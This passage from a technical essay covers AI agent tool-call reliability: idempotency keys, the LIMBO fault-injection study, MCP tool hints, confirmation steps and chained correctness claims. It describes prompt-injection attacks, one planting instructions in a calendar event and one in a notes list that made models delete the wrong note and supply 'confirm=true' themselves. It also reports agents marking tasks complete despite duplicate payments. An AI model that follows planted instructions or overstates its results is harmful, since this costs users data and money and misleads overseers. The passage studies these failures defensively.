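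*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes a wrapper for AI agents that checks before it retries. The paper acknowledges that when the service has no other protection, duplicates can still occur in a "small window". By Li's argument, that window is as long as the longest delay, which may not be short.

### Idempotency keys

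An idempotency key lets the service recognise a repeated request. The shop creates an identifier for the refund and sends it with every attempt. In the notation of the earlier billing services, a provider that supports keys could work like this:

```
refund(k, o, c)  in state (keys, n, ledger)
  if k is new:      answer:     receipt n for order o, c cents
                    new state:  (keys with k ↦ receipt n, n+1,
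                                 ledger with c more for o's customer)
  if k is stored:   answer:     the receipt stored for k
                    new state:  unchanged
```

Li's second proposition gives conditions under which keys are enough. The service must execute each key at most once and return the original outcome for any repeat. If a batch of operations stops halfway, a repeat must continue from where it stopped. The caller then only needs to resend the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

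```
If    the service meets these conditions,
then  the policy executes the operation exactly once, whether the
      first request went missing, executed, is late, executed in
      part, or arrived twice
```

Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any duplicate the network made, so at most one takes effect. An acknowledgement means that at least one did, and therefore exactly one. The proof assumes that an acknowledgement eventually arrives, so if the provider goes out of business first, the shop may still not know whether the request took effect.

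A provider can also break the conditions by updating the keys and the ledger in separate steps. In the model above, the provider updates both in one step. If a real server credits the customer and crashes before it stores the key, the next attempt credits the customer again.

Services also delete old keys, so the retry policy is safe only for a limited time. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that Stripe may remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which a request with the same key counts as new. Newer parts of Stripe's service have a 30-day period, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives only 30 minutes. Stripe recommends that callers stop retrying after 24 hours and check the payment's record, Stripe's dashboard and its notifications to find out what happened. If that fails, it recommends contacting customer support before trying again.

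The stored outcome can be uninformative. Stripe saves the first response for each key, even a 500 error, and returns it on every repeat. This prevents a retry from executing the operation again, but the shop still doesn't know whether the first attempt worked and can't find out by repeating the request, so Li's second condition isn't fully met.

The shop has to choose a key that identifies the claim. If it generates a new random key for each attempt, the provider treats every attempt as a separate refund. If it uses the order number, two legitimate 500-cent refunds for two broken cups from the same order become one. Mansoor and colleagues compute keys from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to some period. A program should compute such a key once and store it, because a retry that recomputes it in the next period would get a different key. Even then,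 two identical refunds within one period would share a key.

Some operations don't need keys. In Li's test environment, repeating a full refund has no effect because the service rejects the second request. Partial refunds do need keys, because a customer who paid 2,000 cents can receive a 500-cent refund twice.

### Testing agents against lost replies

AI agents make these decisions whenever a tool call times out. Li built LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services, including billing, email, support tickets and software deployment. It gives agents ordinary tasks, such as charging two customers for an invoice, and injects one of twelve kinds of fault into a chosen request. Four of the faults produce identical timeouts, but the service may have executed the request, may never execute it, or may execute it later, after either 90 seconds or a random delay of up to two hours. LIMBO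 then counts the effects in its own ledger, so the results don't depend on what the agent reports.

The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models from five companies. Six of them form a group of stronger, "frontier" models. Their rates of duplicated effects varied enormously with the fault:

| Fault | Can an immediate check settle it? | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed the request, but the reply was lost | Yes | 0.5% |
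| The service executed the request but returned error 500 | Yes | 8% |
| The request was still in flight and executed 90 seconds later | No | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | No | 74% |

After a lost reply, the frontier models nearly always checked before acting, and the check was correct. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of these runs and 47% of those with a misleading 500 error. When the request was still in flight, the same check found nothing, so the agents sent the request again, as in Li's first proposition.

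All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request still created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose lists lag behind the ledger. They waited for the documented lag, counting from the error, but the lag begins when the request executes, and they couldn't know when that was.

The 74% figure for double delivery mostly reflects how many of the tool operations tested in LIMBO lacked protection against repeats. It barely differs between the frontier models because the agent gets a normal success message and has no reason to check anything.

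Agents duplicated operations more often when they could look up the results (28% to 31%) than when they could not (13%). Frontier agents trusted a list of results when they had one, but without one they usually asked a human operator, who in LIMBO answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. Being unable to check made them more cautious, which is an argument for making an unknown outcome hard to overlook.

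Li then changed the tools so that every operation that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted an idempotency key. The agents used keys in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where an agent repeated a late request with its original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second, for instance by appending "-retry1".

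Waiting was a good alternative only when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking succeeded in 99% of runs, slightly better than the agents' own use of keys. With random delays of up to two hours, waiting a full hour succeeded in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When the surrounding software attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, and they took a minute and a half.

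Networking libraries that resend slow requests make exactly-once execution less likely. When Li added this behaviour, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A typed program whose gateway library used such a networking library would have the same problem, and its trace would show a single refund even if the request had been sent more than once.

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Some of these agents could not have known about the duplicate, because a request delivered twice looks like an ordinary success. A person reading the report would also have had no reason to look for a second payment.

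The services are simulated, and Li chose which faults to inject and how long the delays lasted. The percentages therefore measure how often agents create duplicates once a particular fault has occurred, and don't predict how many of the shop's refunds will go wrong. Li added the experiments with keys and waiting after the original plan, and so describes them as exploratory. Still, the main pattern agrees with the two proofs. Every task told the agent to do everything exactly once, and removing that sentence increased duplicates, so agents with ordinary instructions might well do worse.

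### What the type can require

The shop can build several of these lessons into its types:

```
refund     : (ClaimKey, Order, Cents) →{Billing}
             Confirmed Refund | Failed Reason | Unknown ClaimKey
closeClaim : Refund →{FileWrite} Unit
undoRefund : Refund →{Billing} Unit
```

Suppose only the gateway library can create values of the types ClaimKey and Refund, much as only ELBA's library can create a trusted bibliography entry. The library makes each ClaimKey from a stored claim, so code can't omit the key or create a new one for a retry. That removes both causes of the duplicates that remained in LIMBO. Code needs a Refund to close a claim or undo a refund, and it can get one only from a Confirmed result. An unknown outcome therefore can't lead to a missing payment or a wrongly compensated one unless the library has a bug.

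These rules apply only to a running program. If the shop's computer crashes just after sending the request, the Unknown value is never created, so the library has to store the key before it sends anything. The checker also can't verify that the code for the Unknown case handles the problem well. Code that only writes the problem to a log will compile, even if nobody reads the log.

The provider must recognise the idempotency key, store it together with the credit, and keep it for longer than any retry or delayed request might take. If it doesn't support keys, it would have to guarantee a limit on delays and offer a reliable list of refunds. `refund` has the same type whether or not the provider does any of this. One of LIMBO's tools publishes posts on four social platforms and accepts an idempotency key for all of them, but only one platform uses it.

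A provider that handles keys correctly still controls only its own part of the payment. Stripe warns that for some kinds of bank debit, a customer can receive two credits if the shop issues a refund while the customer's bank is disputing the payment. The provider executes the shop's request exactly once, but the second credit comes from the bank, which never received the shop's key.

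## Effect labels published by tool providers

The payment provider knows far more about its service than the shop does, so it could publish a label for each operation, such as "only reads the ledger" or "safe to repeat". These labels resemble the ones in an effect type, but the shop can't check them by reading the code, as a colleague can when one of the shop's programmers declares a module safe. The provider's code stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can change it at any time without updating the label.

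### Safe and idempotent web requests

Web requests have carried labels of this kind since the 1990s. Each request names a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. RFC 9110 (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current standard for HTTP, classes GET as safe, meaning that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change". PUT and DELETE are not safe, but they are idempotent, meaning that several identical requests are intended to have the same effect as one. POST is neither safe nor idempotent.

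In the HTTP standard, GET is a "safe" method, which means that a client sending a GET request is asking only for information. The server may still change something, and the standard doesn't rule out harmful side effects, but the client "cannot be held accountable" for them. If a web address stands for an action such as deleting a page, the site's owner must refuse to perform that action in response to a safe method. The label therefore establishes who is at fault when a GET request changes something, but it doesn't guarantee that nothing will change.

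In May 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a free program that sped up browsing by fetching the links on a page before the user clicked them. Soon afterwards, customers of the software company 37signals reported that pages were vanishing from Backpack, its online organiser. Backpack used ordinary links to delete items, so fetching one of those links in advance deleted the item. The program's requests included the user's login cookie, so Backpack accepted them. The "Are you sure?" box didn't stop them because it was a script that ran only when somebody clicked.

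Google's program was within the rules, because the HTTP standard at the time already advised against using GET for anything except retrieval. Many sites had ignored that advice without trouble. Search engines also follow links automatically, but they don't log in as a customer. The false label did damage only when a program relied on it, much as a C function wrongly imported as pure does harm only when a compiler merges two calls to it. If the shop's staff page had a plain link for refunding each claim, a browser that fetched links in advance could refund every customer on the page.

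### Four hints for agents' tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), through which TACIT's agents send their code, has had similar labels since its revision of March 2025. A provider can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool, which the Model Context Protocol blog lists with their defaults:

| Hint | Meaning of "true" | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
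| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | true |

When a hint is missing, the default assumes the worst, as Flix does when it gives a call to a Java method the effect IO. A tool with no hints is therefore treated as if it might do anything, whereas an effect type rules out any effect it doesn't list. For example, a function without Billing in its type issues no refunds.

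The hints fit some tools badly. The protocol's maintainers advise authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for additive operations. A refund adds an entry to the provider's ledger and deletes nothing, so a provider could honestly set the hint to false for a tool that pays out the shop's money. `idempotentHint` could be true for a refund tool that takes an idempotency key as an argument, but only until the provider deletes the key. Trofimov and Novikov point out that no hint indicates that a tool accepts a key. The client has to find that in the tool's list of arguments. Trofimov and Novikov also compared the hints with what a service must offer to exclude each anomaly in their catalogue, and found that the hints could not fully express any of these requirements.

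Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the 2026 specification, which keeps this rule. The most relevant change in the latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, removes sessions from the protocol, and a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to the next (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

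### What an untrusted hint is worth

The people who designed the hints disagreed from the start about how far clients should trust them. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title. The project eventually called all the annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* takes a position closer to Hosmer's, advising C# programmers that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

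The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. A client that follows them already assumes that an unlabelled tool is destructive, so `destructiveHint: true` doesn't change what it does. Only hints with the opposite values can, and because those all relax a precaution, the client needs to trust their source. Warnings from untrusted providers are fairly safe to heed, since a false one leads only to an unnecessary question to the user, but they help only clients that don't follow the defaults. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, clients vary in how strictly they follow them.

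How much trust a relaxing hint needs depends on the stakes. Suppose the shop's agent asks an employee before each tool call, which costs 5 cents of the employee's time, and that one harmful call costs 500 cents on average. If q is the chance that a call to a tool marked read-only does harm, then skipping the question saves money when

```
q × 500 < 5,   that is,   q < 1%
```

The shop may find q easy to estimate for a supplier it has used for years. Estimating q for an unknown server is much harder, because an attacker can choose the label after learning what clients do with it. An attacker has more reason to mark a harmful tool read-only as more clients skip the question for read-only tools.

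The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. If a proposed annotation is useful only when it is true, they want it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime instead. This is sensible, but `readOnlyHint` itself nearly fails the test, because its most common use is to skip a confirmation, which is a mistake if the hint is false.

SHILL's contracts for subprocesses meet this stricter standard because the kernel blocks whatever a contract doesn't allow. The shop could run a local tool server in a similar sandbox, but not the payment provider's servers. It could ask the provider for an access key that permits lookups but not refunds. It would still have to trust the provider to reject refund requests, though it would no longer depend on the provider describing the tool correctly.

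### Tools in combination

Some risks come from combining tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, uses "lethal trifecta" to describe an agent that can access private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. A prompt injection in that text can make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Researchers demonstrated this with an agent that had a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. They put the injected instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event.

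An effect system would detect the combination by taking the union of the tools' labels and checking it for all three. The four hints can't support this check because they don't distinguish a tool that reads customers' letters from one that reads the weather. The Model Context Protocol blog lists five open proposals that would add or extend labels, including one on trust and sensitivity by people at GitHub and OpenAI. A group of companies is also discussing whether servers should label individual replies as well as tools, which would help when a tool returns public text on one call and private text on another.

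### How many tools have hints

Trofimov and Novikov counted annotations on hosted servers, which run on somebody else's machines. They requested tool lists from all 9,234 remote servers in a 27 July 2026 snapshot of the official MCP registry, and about half (4,838) returned at least one tool. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that people install on their own computers. He drew 400 packages at random from 7,258 candidates and tried to start each one once, without repairs or credentials, but only 195 started.

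| | Hosted servers | Hosted servers, without the largest publisher | Local servers, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that responded | 4,838 | 3,564 | 195 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 54,064 | 2,766 |
| Tools with no hints | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |

Most of the gap between 26.0% and 58.8% comes from one publisher, Pipeworx, which supplied 45.0% of the hosted tools and set all four hints on every one. Most of its tools share one pattern (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world), which appears on 39.9% of all hosted tools but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. The 26.0% figure is correct for the registry's hosted tools but a poor guide to what a typical author does.

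The remaining gap, 47.2% against 58.8%, may not mean much. The two studies cover different kinds of server. Also, of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, so the sample's 2,766 tools reflect only 194 decisions about annotation. One server offered 300 tools, and a different choice by its author would have moved the result by almost 11 points.

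Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of well-known servers with the same method, and 41.5% of their tools had no hints. Estimates of coverage based on popular servers will therefore probably be too high.

A tool's hints may still give a client little information about risk. `destructiveHint` applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and Trofimov and Novikov found that just 12.9% of all tools have the hint and meet that condition. Providers explicitly marked 3.1% of all tools as destructive, and excluding Pipeworx hardly changes that figure.

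### Descriptions compared with code

Counting hints doesn't show whether they are true. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, studied a related question by comparing tools' written descriptions with their source code. They didn't test the four hints, but a model chooses tools largely by their descriptions. In simplified form, they counted a tool as consistent on these conditions:

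```
what the description promises  =  what the code does
side effects in the code       ⊆  side effects in the description
```

The second condition has the same form as effect soundness, but Shi and colleagues checked it with a language model instead of typing rules. Their program collected the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions in the project up to three levels deep. It then asked the model whether the description was consistent with the code and, separately, whether it was inconsistent, because models tend to give the answer that a question's wording suggests. If the two answers conflicted, a third query decided the result.

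They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 17,030 of these had both a description and code to compare. The program classified 1,907 tools as inconsistent, or 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of those compared. The most common fault was a description that listed more than the code did. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 470. In one example, a tool described as a weather lookup also saves the city to the user's history and reports the query to an analytics service.

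To check the program, the researchers examined 200 tools it had classified as inconsistent and 200 it had classified as consistent. They found eight errors in the first group and five in the second. The program classified more than 15,000 tools as consistent. If 2.5% of those classifications were wrong, it missed nearly 380 inconsistent tools, and the true total would be about 2,200, or 13% of the tools compared. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

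The method also needs the source code. The shop could use it on a tool server that it installs itself, but not on the payment provider's service unless the provider publishes the code and runs that version.

### Who asks before a deletion

Even an accurate hint helps only if somebody acts on it. Yao and colleagues therefore studied both the servers that offer destructive tools and the applications that call them. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A refund tool would count, whatever value its provider set for `destructiveHint`.

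On the server side, the study sampled 1,000 code repositories from the registry, and two language models classified the tools by reading the code. Two people independently classified 60 of the tools and agreed with the models about the kind of confirmation in 58 cases. An estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own. About 70% also had no destructive hint, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 43% to 88%.

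A server can also send the user a question through the application, but some applications don't pass these questions on. When a question wasn't passed on, 130 of the 168 tools that used this method could by default still run without a human answer. Many of the 130 instead accept an argument such as `confirm=true`, which the model can fill in itself.

On the application side, 32 of 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits had no approval step in their default settings. A destructive hint changed nothing in 39 of the 41, because the software either asked the user regardless or never asked. Only the coding agent Codex CLI based its decision on the annotations, while another agent, Qwen Code, left the decision to a language model. Some developers expect the other side to ask for confirmation. The developer of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its own confirmation by default,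 reasoning that MCP clients already check destructive calls. Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in the sample with each of 25 applications, and in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without a human decision.

They also tested this on a small server that held a list of notes. The user asked to delete one note, but the list contained a planted instruction to delete another. Four of the five language models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 runs, while the fifth never did. When the tool required `confirm=true`, the models often supplied it even if the planted text hadn't mentioned it. A confirmation that the calling program can supply itself gives no more protection than Backpack's dialog box gave against Google's prefetching.

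Applications could instead follow the protocol's defaults and ask the user unless a hint marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the share of destructive pairs without approval from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the share of pairs in which an application asks about a tool that isn't destructive would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, and people who see that many questions may stop reading them.

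The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with a hint that marks them as safe and no confirmation by the server. This is probably the closest figure to a measured rate of false safety hints, but it covers only tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive. Including the others raises it to at least 10.6%. Some providers may also have set the hint in good faith, because the researchers count sending a message as destructive and a provider may regard it as purely additive.

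The 5.4% also differs from the q that the shop needs because it is the share of destructive tools that have a safe-looking hint, not the share of tools with such a hint that are destructive. Suppose one tool in ten is destructive. If tool authors mark half of all harmless tools as safe, about 1.2% of the tools marked safe are destructive. If they mark only a tenth, the figure is 5.7%. These are still rates per tool, and q also depends on how often the agent calls each tool and whether the call was a mistake.

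### Whether an action can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose more detailed labels, based on what it would take to reverse a successful call:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing |
| R1 | The caller can restore the previous state exactly |
| R2 | A known further action makes up for it at a limited cost |
| R3 | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
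| R4 | Nobody can reverse it |

Each of 536 tools from 20 servers was given a draft class, and published hints were found for 481 of them. These hints were translated into classes for comparison. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive closed-world tools became R3, and non-destructive closed-world tools became R1. The translated class differed from the draft class for 118 of the 481 tools (24.5%). It was more cautious for 85 of these and less cautious for 33.

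The result mainly shows how little four yes-or-no answers can express, and it isn't an error rate for the hints. Waghmare and Sufi drafted their classes with help from an AI system, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 stayed the same. Translating the hints into classes also produces many of the differences by itself. Of the 85 tools with a more cautious hint, 81 count as more cautious because the translation puts every open-world tool that isn't read-only into R4. The translation also never produces R2, so all 13 R2 tools with hints count as differences.

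Hints marked 292 of the 481 tools as read-only. The draft put ten of these in R4 and two in R1, so about 4% may be wrongly marked as read-only, which is the kind of error that matters to the shop. Somebody would have to examine the twelve tools to find out whether the hints or the draft classes are wrong. The 14 servers were not chosen at random, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

A finer label can still be false in some circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi put `git_commit`, which records a version of a project's files, in class R1 because a standard Git command undoes it. In their tests, the command restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit. But if the commit completed a merge of two versions, the command did not restore the record that a merge was in progress.

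In another test, an agent created a database table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to its state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the other person's row. Whether a call can be undone may therefore depend on what happens after it, which the tool's provider can't know when writing the label.

A tool's effect can also depend on its arguments. A tool that runs database queries may only read for one query and delete everything for another. Waghmare and Sufi's labels include rules that pick a class based on the arguments, with the tool's most serious class as the fallback. All 738 checks on these rules passed, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore confirm that the software follows the labels but don't test whether the labels are right.

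### Declarations in a simulated world

Effect labels can support much stronger checks if the same people write the tools, the labels and the world that the tools act on. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulation of this kind, EffectWorld, for training and testing small language models. Each tool in it declares one of four effects (pure, read, write or destructive), whether repeating it is harmless, and a footprint, which is the set of resources it reads and writes:

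```
find_events(...)       read          reads every event
update_event(id, ...)  write         reads and writes event id
send_email(...)        destructive   repeating it sends another email
```

They call a run effect-safe if the user has confirmed every destructive call beforehand, no write with a cumulative effect occurs twice, and the agent has read whatever it changes. A program checks this by repeating the agent's calls in a fresh copy of the world. It also compares the final state with the task's goal and fails the run if anything beyond that goal has changed.

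An optimiser can use the footprints to find wasted calls, much as a compiler removes repeated work from pure code. If an agent reads the same event twice without writing to it in between, the second read is unnecessary. EffectWorld's optimiser removes it, repeats the shortened run in a fresh copy and accepts the change only if the final state is the same and no new errors appear.

In the checks, a small model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on EffectWorld's examples, it made none. The improvement carried over only partly to a simulated online shop with tools that the model had never used. In 547 tasks there, the untrained model made seven unconfirmed purchases, cancellations or refunds, and a version trained on cleaned-up data made 24. When Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effects into the tool descriptions and varied the tools'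 names during training, the number fell to 19, which may be chance. A model can therefore make unconfirmed calls even when the labels are correct, so the surrounding software has to enforce any rule about confirmation.

Part of this method would work with the payment provider's real service. If the shop takes the provider's labels as given, it can check from its own log that an employee confirmed every destructive call and that the agent read each order before changing it. Both rules concern only calls and confirmations, so the shop can record everything it needs to check them.

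The shop can't use the same checks on the state, because it can't start a fresh copy of the provider's ledger and issue the refunds again to see what changes. It could repeat the run in the provider's test account, but that would just be another dummy billing service. The provider's footprints would also have to cover everything a call affects, including the customer's bank and the fraud filter. A second read of the same order may be necessary after all, because in a real shop other people change orders while the agent is working.

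Suppose the provider labels its refund lookup as a read, but each lookup also restarts any stalled refund. In EffectWorld, repeating the run would reveal an unexpected change in the ledger, so the run would fail. With the live service, the shop's log contains only lookups, which the agent may make without permission any number of times. The run therefore counts as effect-safe even if one of those lookups sent a customer 500 cents.

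## Carrying one claim across several boundaries

A real refund often crosses several boundaries. Suppose the shop's agent writes a typed snippet that calls `refund` in the gateway library. The library uses an HTTP library written in C to contact a tool server, which another company runs so that shops can reach many payment providers through one interface. The tool server passes the request to the provider's billing service, and the provider sends the money to the customer's bank. The shop wants to know that one run of the snippet pays the customer at most 500 cents.

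### The refund in six steps

Nobody can vouch for that claim alone, so the shop has to assemble it from a smaller claim about each step.

| Step | Claim | Who vouches for it | Assumption added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed snippet | It acts on the outside only through gateway functions | The compiler's developers | The checker has no relevant bug |
| Gateway function | Each run requests one refund, of at most 500 cents, under one key | The library's author | The run-time check works |
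| Native HTTP library | It sends only copies of that request | The C programmers | The library has no memory error or hidden feature |
| Tool server | It forwards each copy with the same amount and key | The company that runs it | The server behaves as documented |
| Billing service | It executes each key at most once | The payment provider | The provider stores keys correctly and for long enough |
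| Bank | It posts each credit once | The customer's bank | The bank doesn't add a credit of its own |

Each claim starts where the one above it ends, so they combine like this:

```
If    assuming A1, the run causes only events in B1
and   assuming A2, events in B1 cause only events in B2
      ...
and   assuming A6, events in B5 cause only events in B6
then  assuming A1, A2, ... and A6, the run causes only events in B6
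```

B1 contains the permitted calls to gateway functions, and B6 contains payments to the customer totaling at most 500 cents. The conclusion still depends on all six assumptions. The shop can remove one only by proving it, and the proof will usually have assumptions of its own.

The two sides of each boundary must also agree on what B1, B2 and so on mean. If the gateway function sends amounts in cents and the tool server reads them as dollars, a $5 refund sent as 500 becomes a $500 refund, even though each program behaves as documented.

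The six steps are only those visible from the shop. Trofimov and Novikov point out that booking a flight is a single operation for the caller but a workflow of unknown depth on the provider's side. The billing service may likewise depend on a fraud filter, a currency converter and a second company's ledger, each with its own assumptions, and the provider's claim is supposed to cover all of them.

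### How assumptions add up

Suppose the shop is certain about its compiler and gives each of the other five assumptions a probability of 0.98. These figures are invented. The chance that at least one of the five fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances of failing:

```
P(at least one fails)  ≤  5 × 0.02  =  0.10
P(all five hold)       ≥  0.90
```

This inequality is called the union bound, and it doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they are independent, the probability that all five assumptions hold is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so the bound is only slightly lower. If the assumptions always fail together, the probability is 0.98. To get 0.99 from the union bound, the shop would need a probability of 0.998 for each assumption.

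The claim about 500 cents can be true even if an assumption is false. For example, the C library may have a memory error that no refund triggers. The shop can therefore treat 0.90 as a minimum, but only if the five estimates are right. The shop can read and test its own library, so it may have a reasonable basis for that estimate. But it has never seen the tool server's resending code, so an estimate of 0.98 would be little better than a guess. The calculation is also less useful against a hostile agent, which can look for a false assumption and write a snippet that exploits it.

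### Bounds and lost detail

The 500-cent limit depends on the idempotency key. Without the key, copies of the request made at each step multiply the number of possible refunds. If the HTTP library may send each request up to three times and the tool server may forward each copy up to twice, one call to `refund` can lead to 1 × 3 × 2 = 6 refunds, which raises the limit to 3,000 cents. If the tool server instead resends each request until it gets a reply, there is no limit. Stricter types for the agent would not restore one, because even a single request could lead to any number of refunds.

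Sets of effects behave the same way. If the C library might start a shell, the chain's set of effects includes everything the shop's user account can do. The bank may publish a short, precise list of its own effects, but adding that list to the chain's set doesn't make the set smaller.

If every step passes on the shop's key, all six copies carry the same key and the billing service executes at most one of them. But if the tool server replaces the shop's key with a new one for each request it receives, three copies from the HTTP library arrive with three different keys and the billing service issues three refunds, even if it handles keys correctly.

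Labels can lose detail in this way too. Let f(x) be the label that the gateway's author gives to function x, and let g be whatever a later document says about that label. Then

```
if  f(x) = f(y),  then  g(f(x)) = g(f(y)),  whatever g is
```

For example, the author may label both `refund` and `lookUpRefund` as Network, since both send a web request. The payment provider publishes finer labels, which mark lookups as read-only and refunds as destructive. A reviewer who knows only that a snippet has the effect Network can't tell which of the two functions it calls, and so can't use the finer labels. The reviewer could find out by reading the library's source, but that would be replacing the coarse label at the earlier step, which nothing the provider publishes can do.

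### Claims with a date

Each claim in the table describes a particular version of a component, so the combined claim holds for one combination of versions. The shop can keep fixed copies of its compiler, gateway library and C library, but other organisations run the tool server, the billing service and the bank's system, and can update them at any time. If each of these three remote systems changes once every 30 days on average, one of them changes about every ten days.

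Most of these changes will be harmless, but the types don't help to find the harmful ones. For instance, the company behind the tool server might release an update that adds automatic resending to improve reliability. The type of `refund`, its label and the format of its receipts all stay the same. But if the update also creates a new key for each attempt, the claim about 500 cents becomes false.

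The shop should therefore record which versions its claim describes and when somebody last checked them. For a remote service, it relies on the provider to report even the version number. Test results also go out of date, since a test of last month's server is evidence about this month's only assuming nothing relevant has changed.

### Models of the outside world

A proof about a program has to include some model of the calls that leave it. The simplest model treats an outside operation as a mathematical function from arguments to answers. Liu uses it for tool calls in λ_A, the typed language for AI agents whose progress theorem assumes that every tool answers:

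```
if    f(v) = w
then  calling tool f with argument v gives w
```

Liu acknowledges that real services may not fit this model, because they can time out or limit how often clients call them. Under the model, a tool that reports a customer's balance would also have to return the same number before and after a refund. So the model leaves out the ledger and the unknown outcomes that follow lost replies.

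Liu's bound on an agent's costs also depends on what the model counts. The theorem caps the cost of a run at the number of rounds times the cost of the most expensive call. For 20 rounds and calls to a language model at $0.01 each, Liu calculates a maximum of $0.20. The proof counts one outside call per round, but a typical agent calls the language model and then a tool in each round. Liu's own test of the bound allows two calls per round, which raises the limit in the example to $0.40. Neither figure includes resending. If a networking library sends each request up to three times and the service charges for every copy, 20 rounds with two calls each could cost $1.20. Like the bound on refunds, this one needs a limit on resending at every step below the agent.

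Even the developers of verified software have treated outside code as pure functions. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but it calls some helper functions written in OCaml, whose functions need not be pure. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) asks whether this could make the proof inconsistent with what happens at run time. The risk is easiest to see in a line like this:

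```
if fee(order) == fee(order) then pay(order) else payDouble(order)
```

If the proof treats `fee` as a pure function, it follows that the two answers are equal and `payDouble` never runs. But if `fee` is actually impure, the answers may differ and `payDouble` may run. According to the paper, CompCert's code is unlikely to call a helper twice and go wrong because the answers differed. Some of the helpers are also simple enough that a reader can confirm they keep no state between calls. The paper's more careful approach is a monad in which a function may return different values for the same argument, so no proof can assume the two fees are equal.

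CertiKOS, a verified operating system, has a model that can represent a changing world. Its specifications get outside events from an oracle, which here means a function from the history so far to the next event:

```
oracle : list of past events → next event
```

The answer can change because the history grows with each event. For the shop, one oracle might return a receipt after a refund request, another a timeout, and a third a receipt after two timeouts. Each oracle is a fixed function, but the proofs treat it as unknown, so they hold for all of them. Mansky, Honoré and Appel (2020) explain in *Connecting Higher-Order Separation Logic to a First-Order Outside World* that the proofs still assume a few things about every oracle. For example, the oracle for a serial port may return only certain kinds of event, and each value it delivers must fit in a byte.

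Such proofs cover every oracle, just as effect soundness covers every environment, so neither can establish an outcome that depends on which one is present. To conclude that a customer was paid, someone has to make an assumption about the oracle or prove a property of the system behind it.

### Proofs that meet at a system call

*From C to Interaction Trees* (2018) describes a proof about a networked server written in C. The proof takes the behaviour of `recv`, the system call for receiving network data, as an axiom. Mansky and colleagues show how to replace such axioms with proofs about the operating system that carries out the calls.

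Their example program reads digits from the keyboard and prints a running total. Its specification lists the sequences of reads and writes the program may perform, and each call uses up one entry. For printing a character with the system call `putchar`, it amounts to this:

```
before:   the program may write "7" and then do k
call:     putchar("7")
after:    the program may do k
```

The proof about the C program treats this as an axiom about `putchar`. CertiKOS has its own specification of `putchar`, with a proof that its code satisfies it. To join the two proofs, the researchers had to show two things:

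```
what the program guarantees before the call  ⇒  what the system requires
what the system guarantees after the call    ⇒  what the program relies on
```

The main difficulty was that the two proofs describe memory differently. The program's proof attaches extra information to memory, such as which part of the program owns which data, and the CertiKOS proof has no such information. Mansky and colleagues therefore wrote a plainer specification in between. They proved that a proof can drop the extra information before a call and reconstruct it afterwards, as long as the call changes memory only in certain ways. They estimate that about 140 of the roughly 210 platform-independent Linux system calls could have specifications of this kind. Somebody has to do this work once for each system call, and every program that uses the call can then rely on it.

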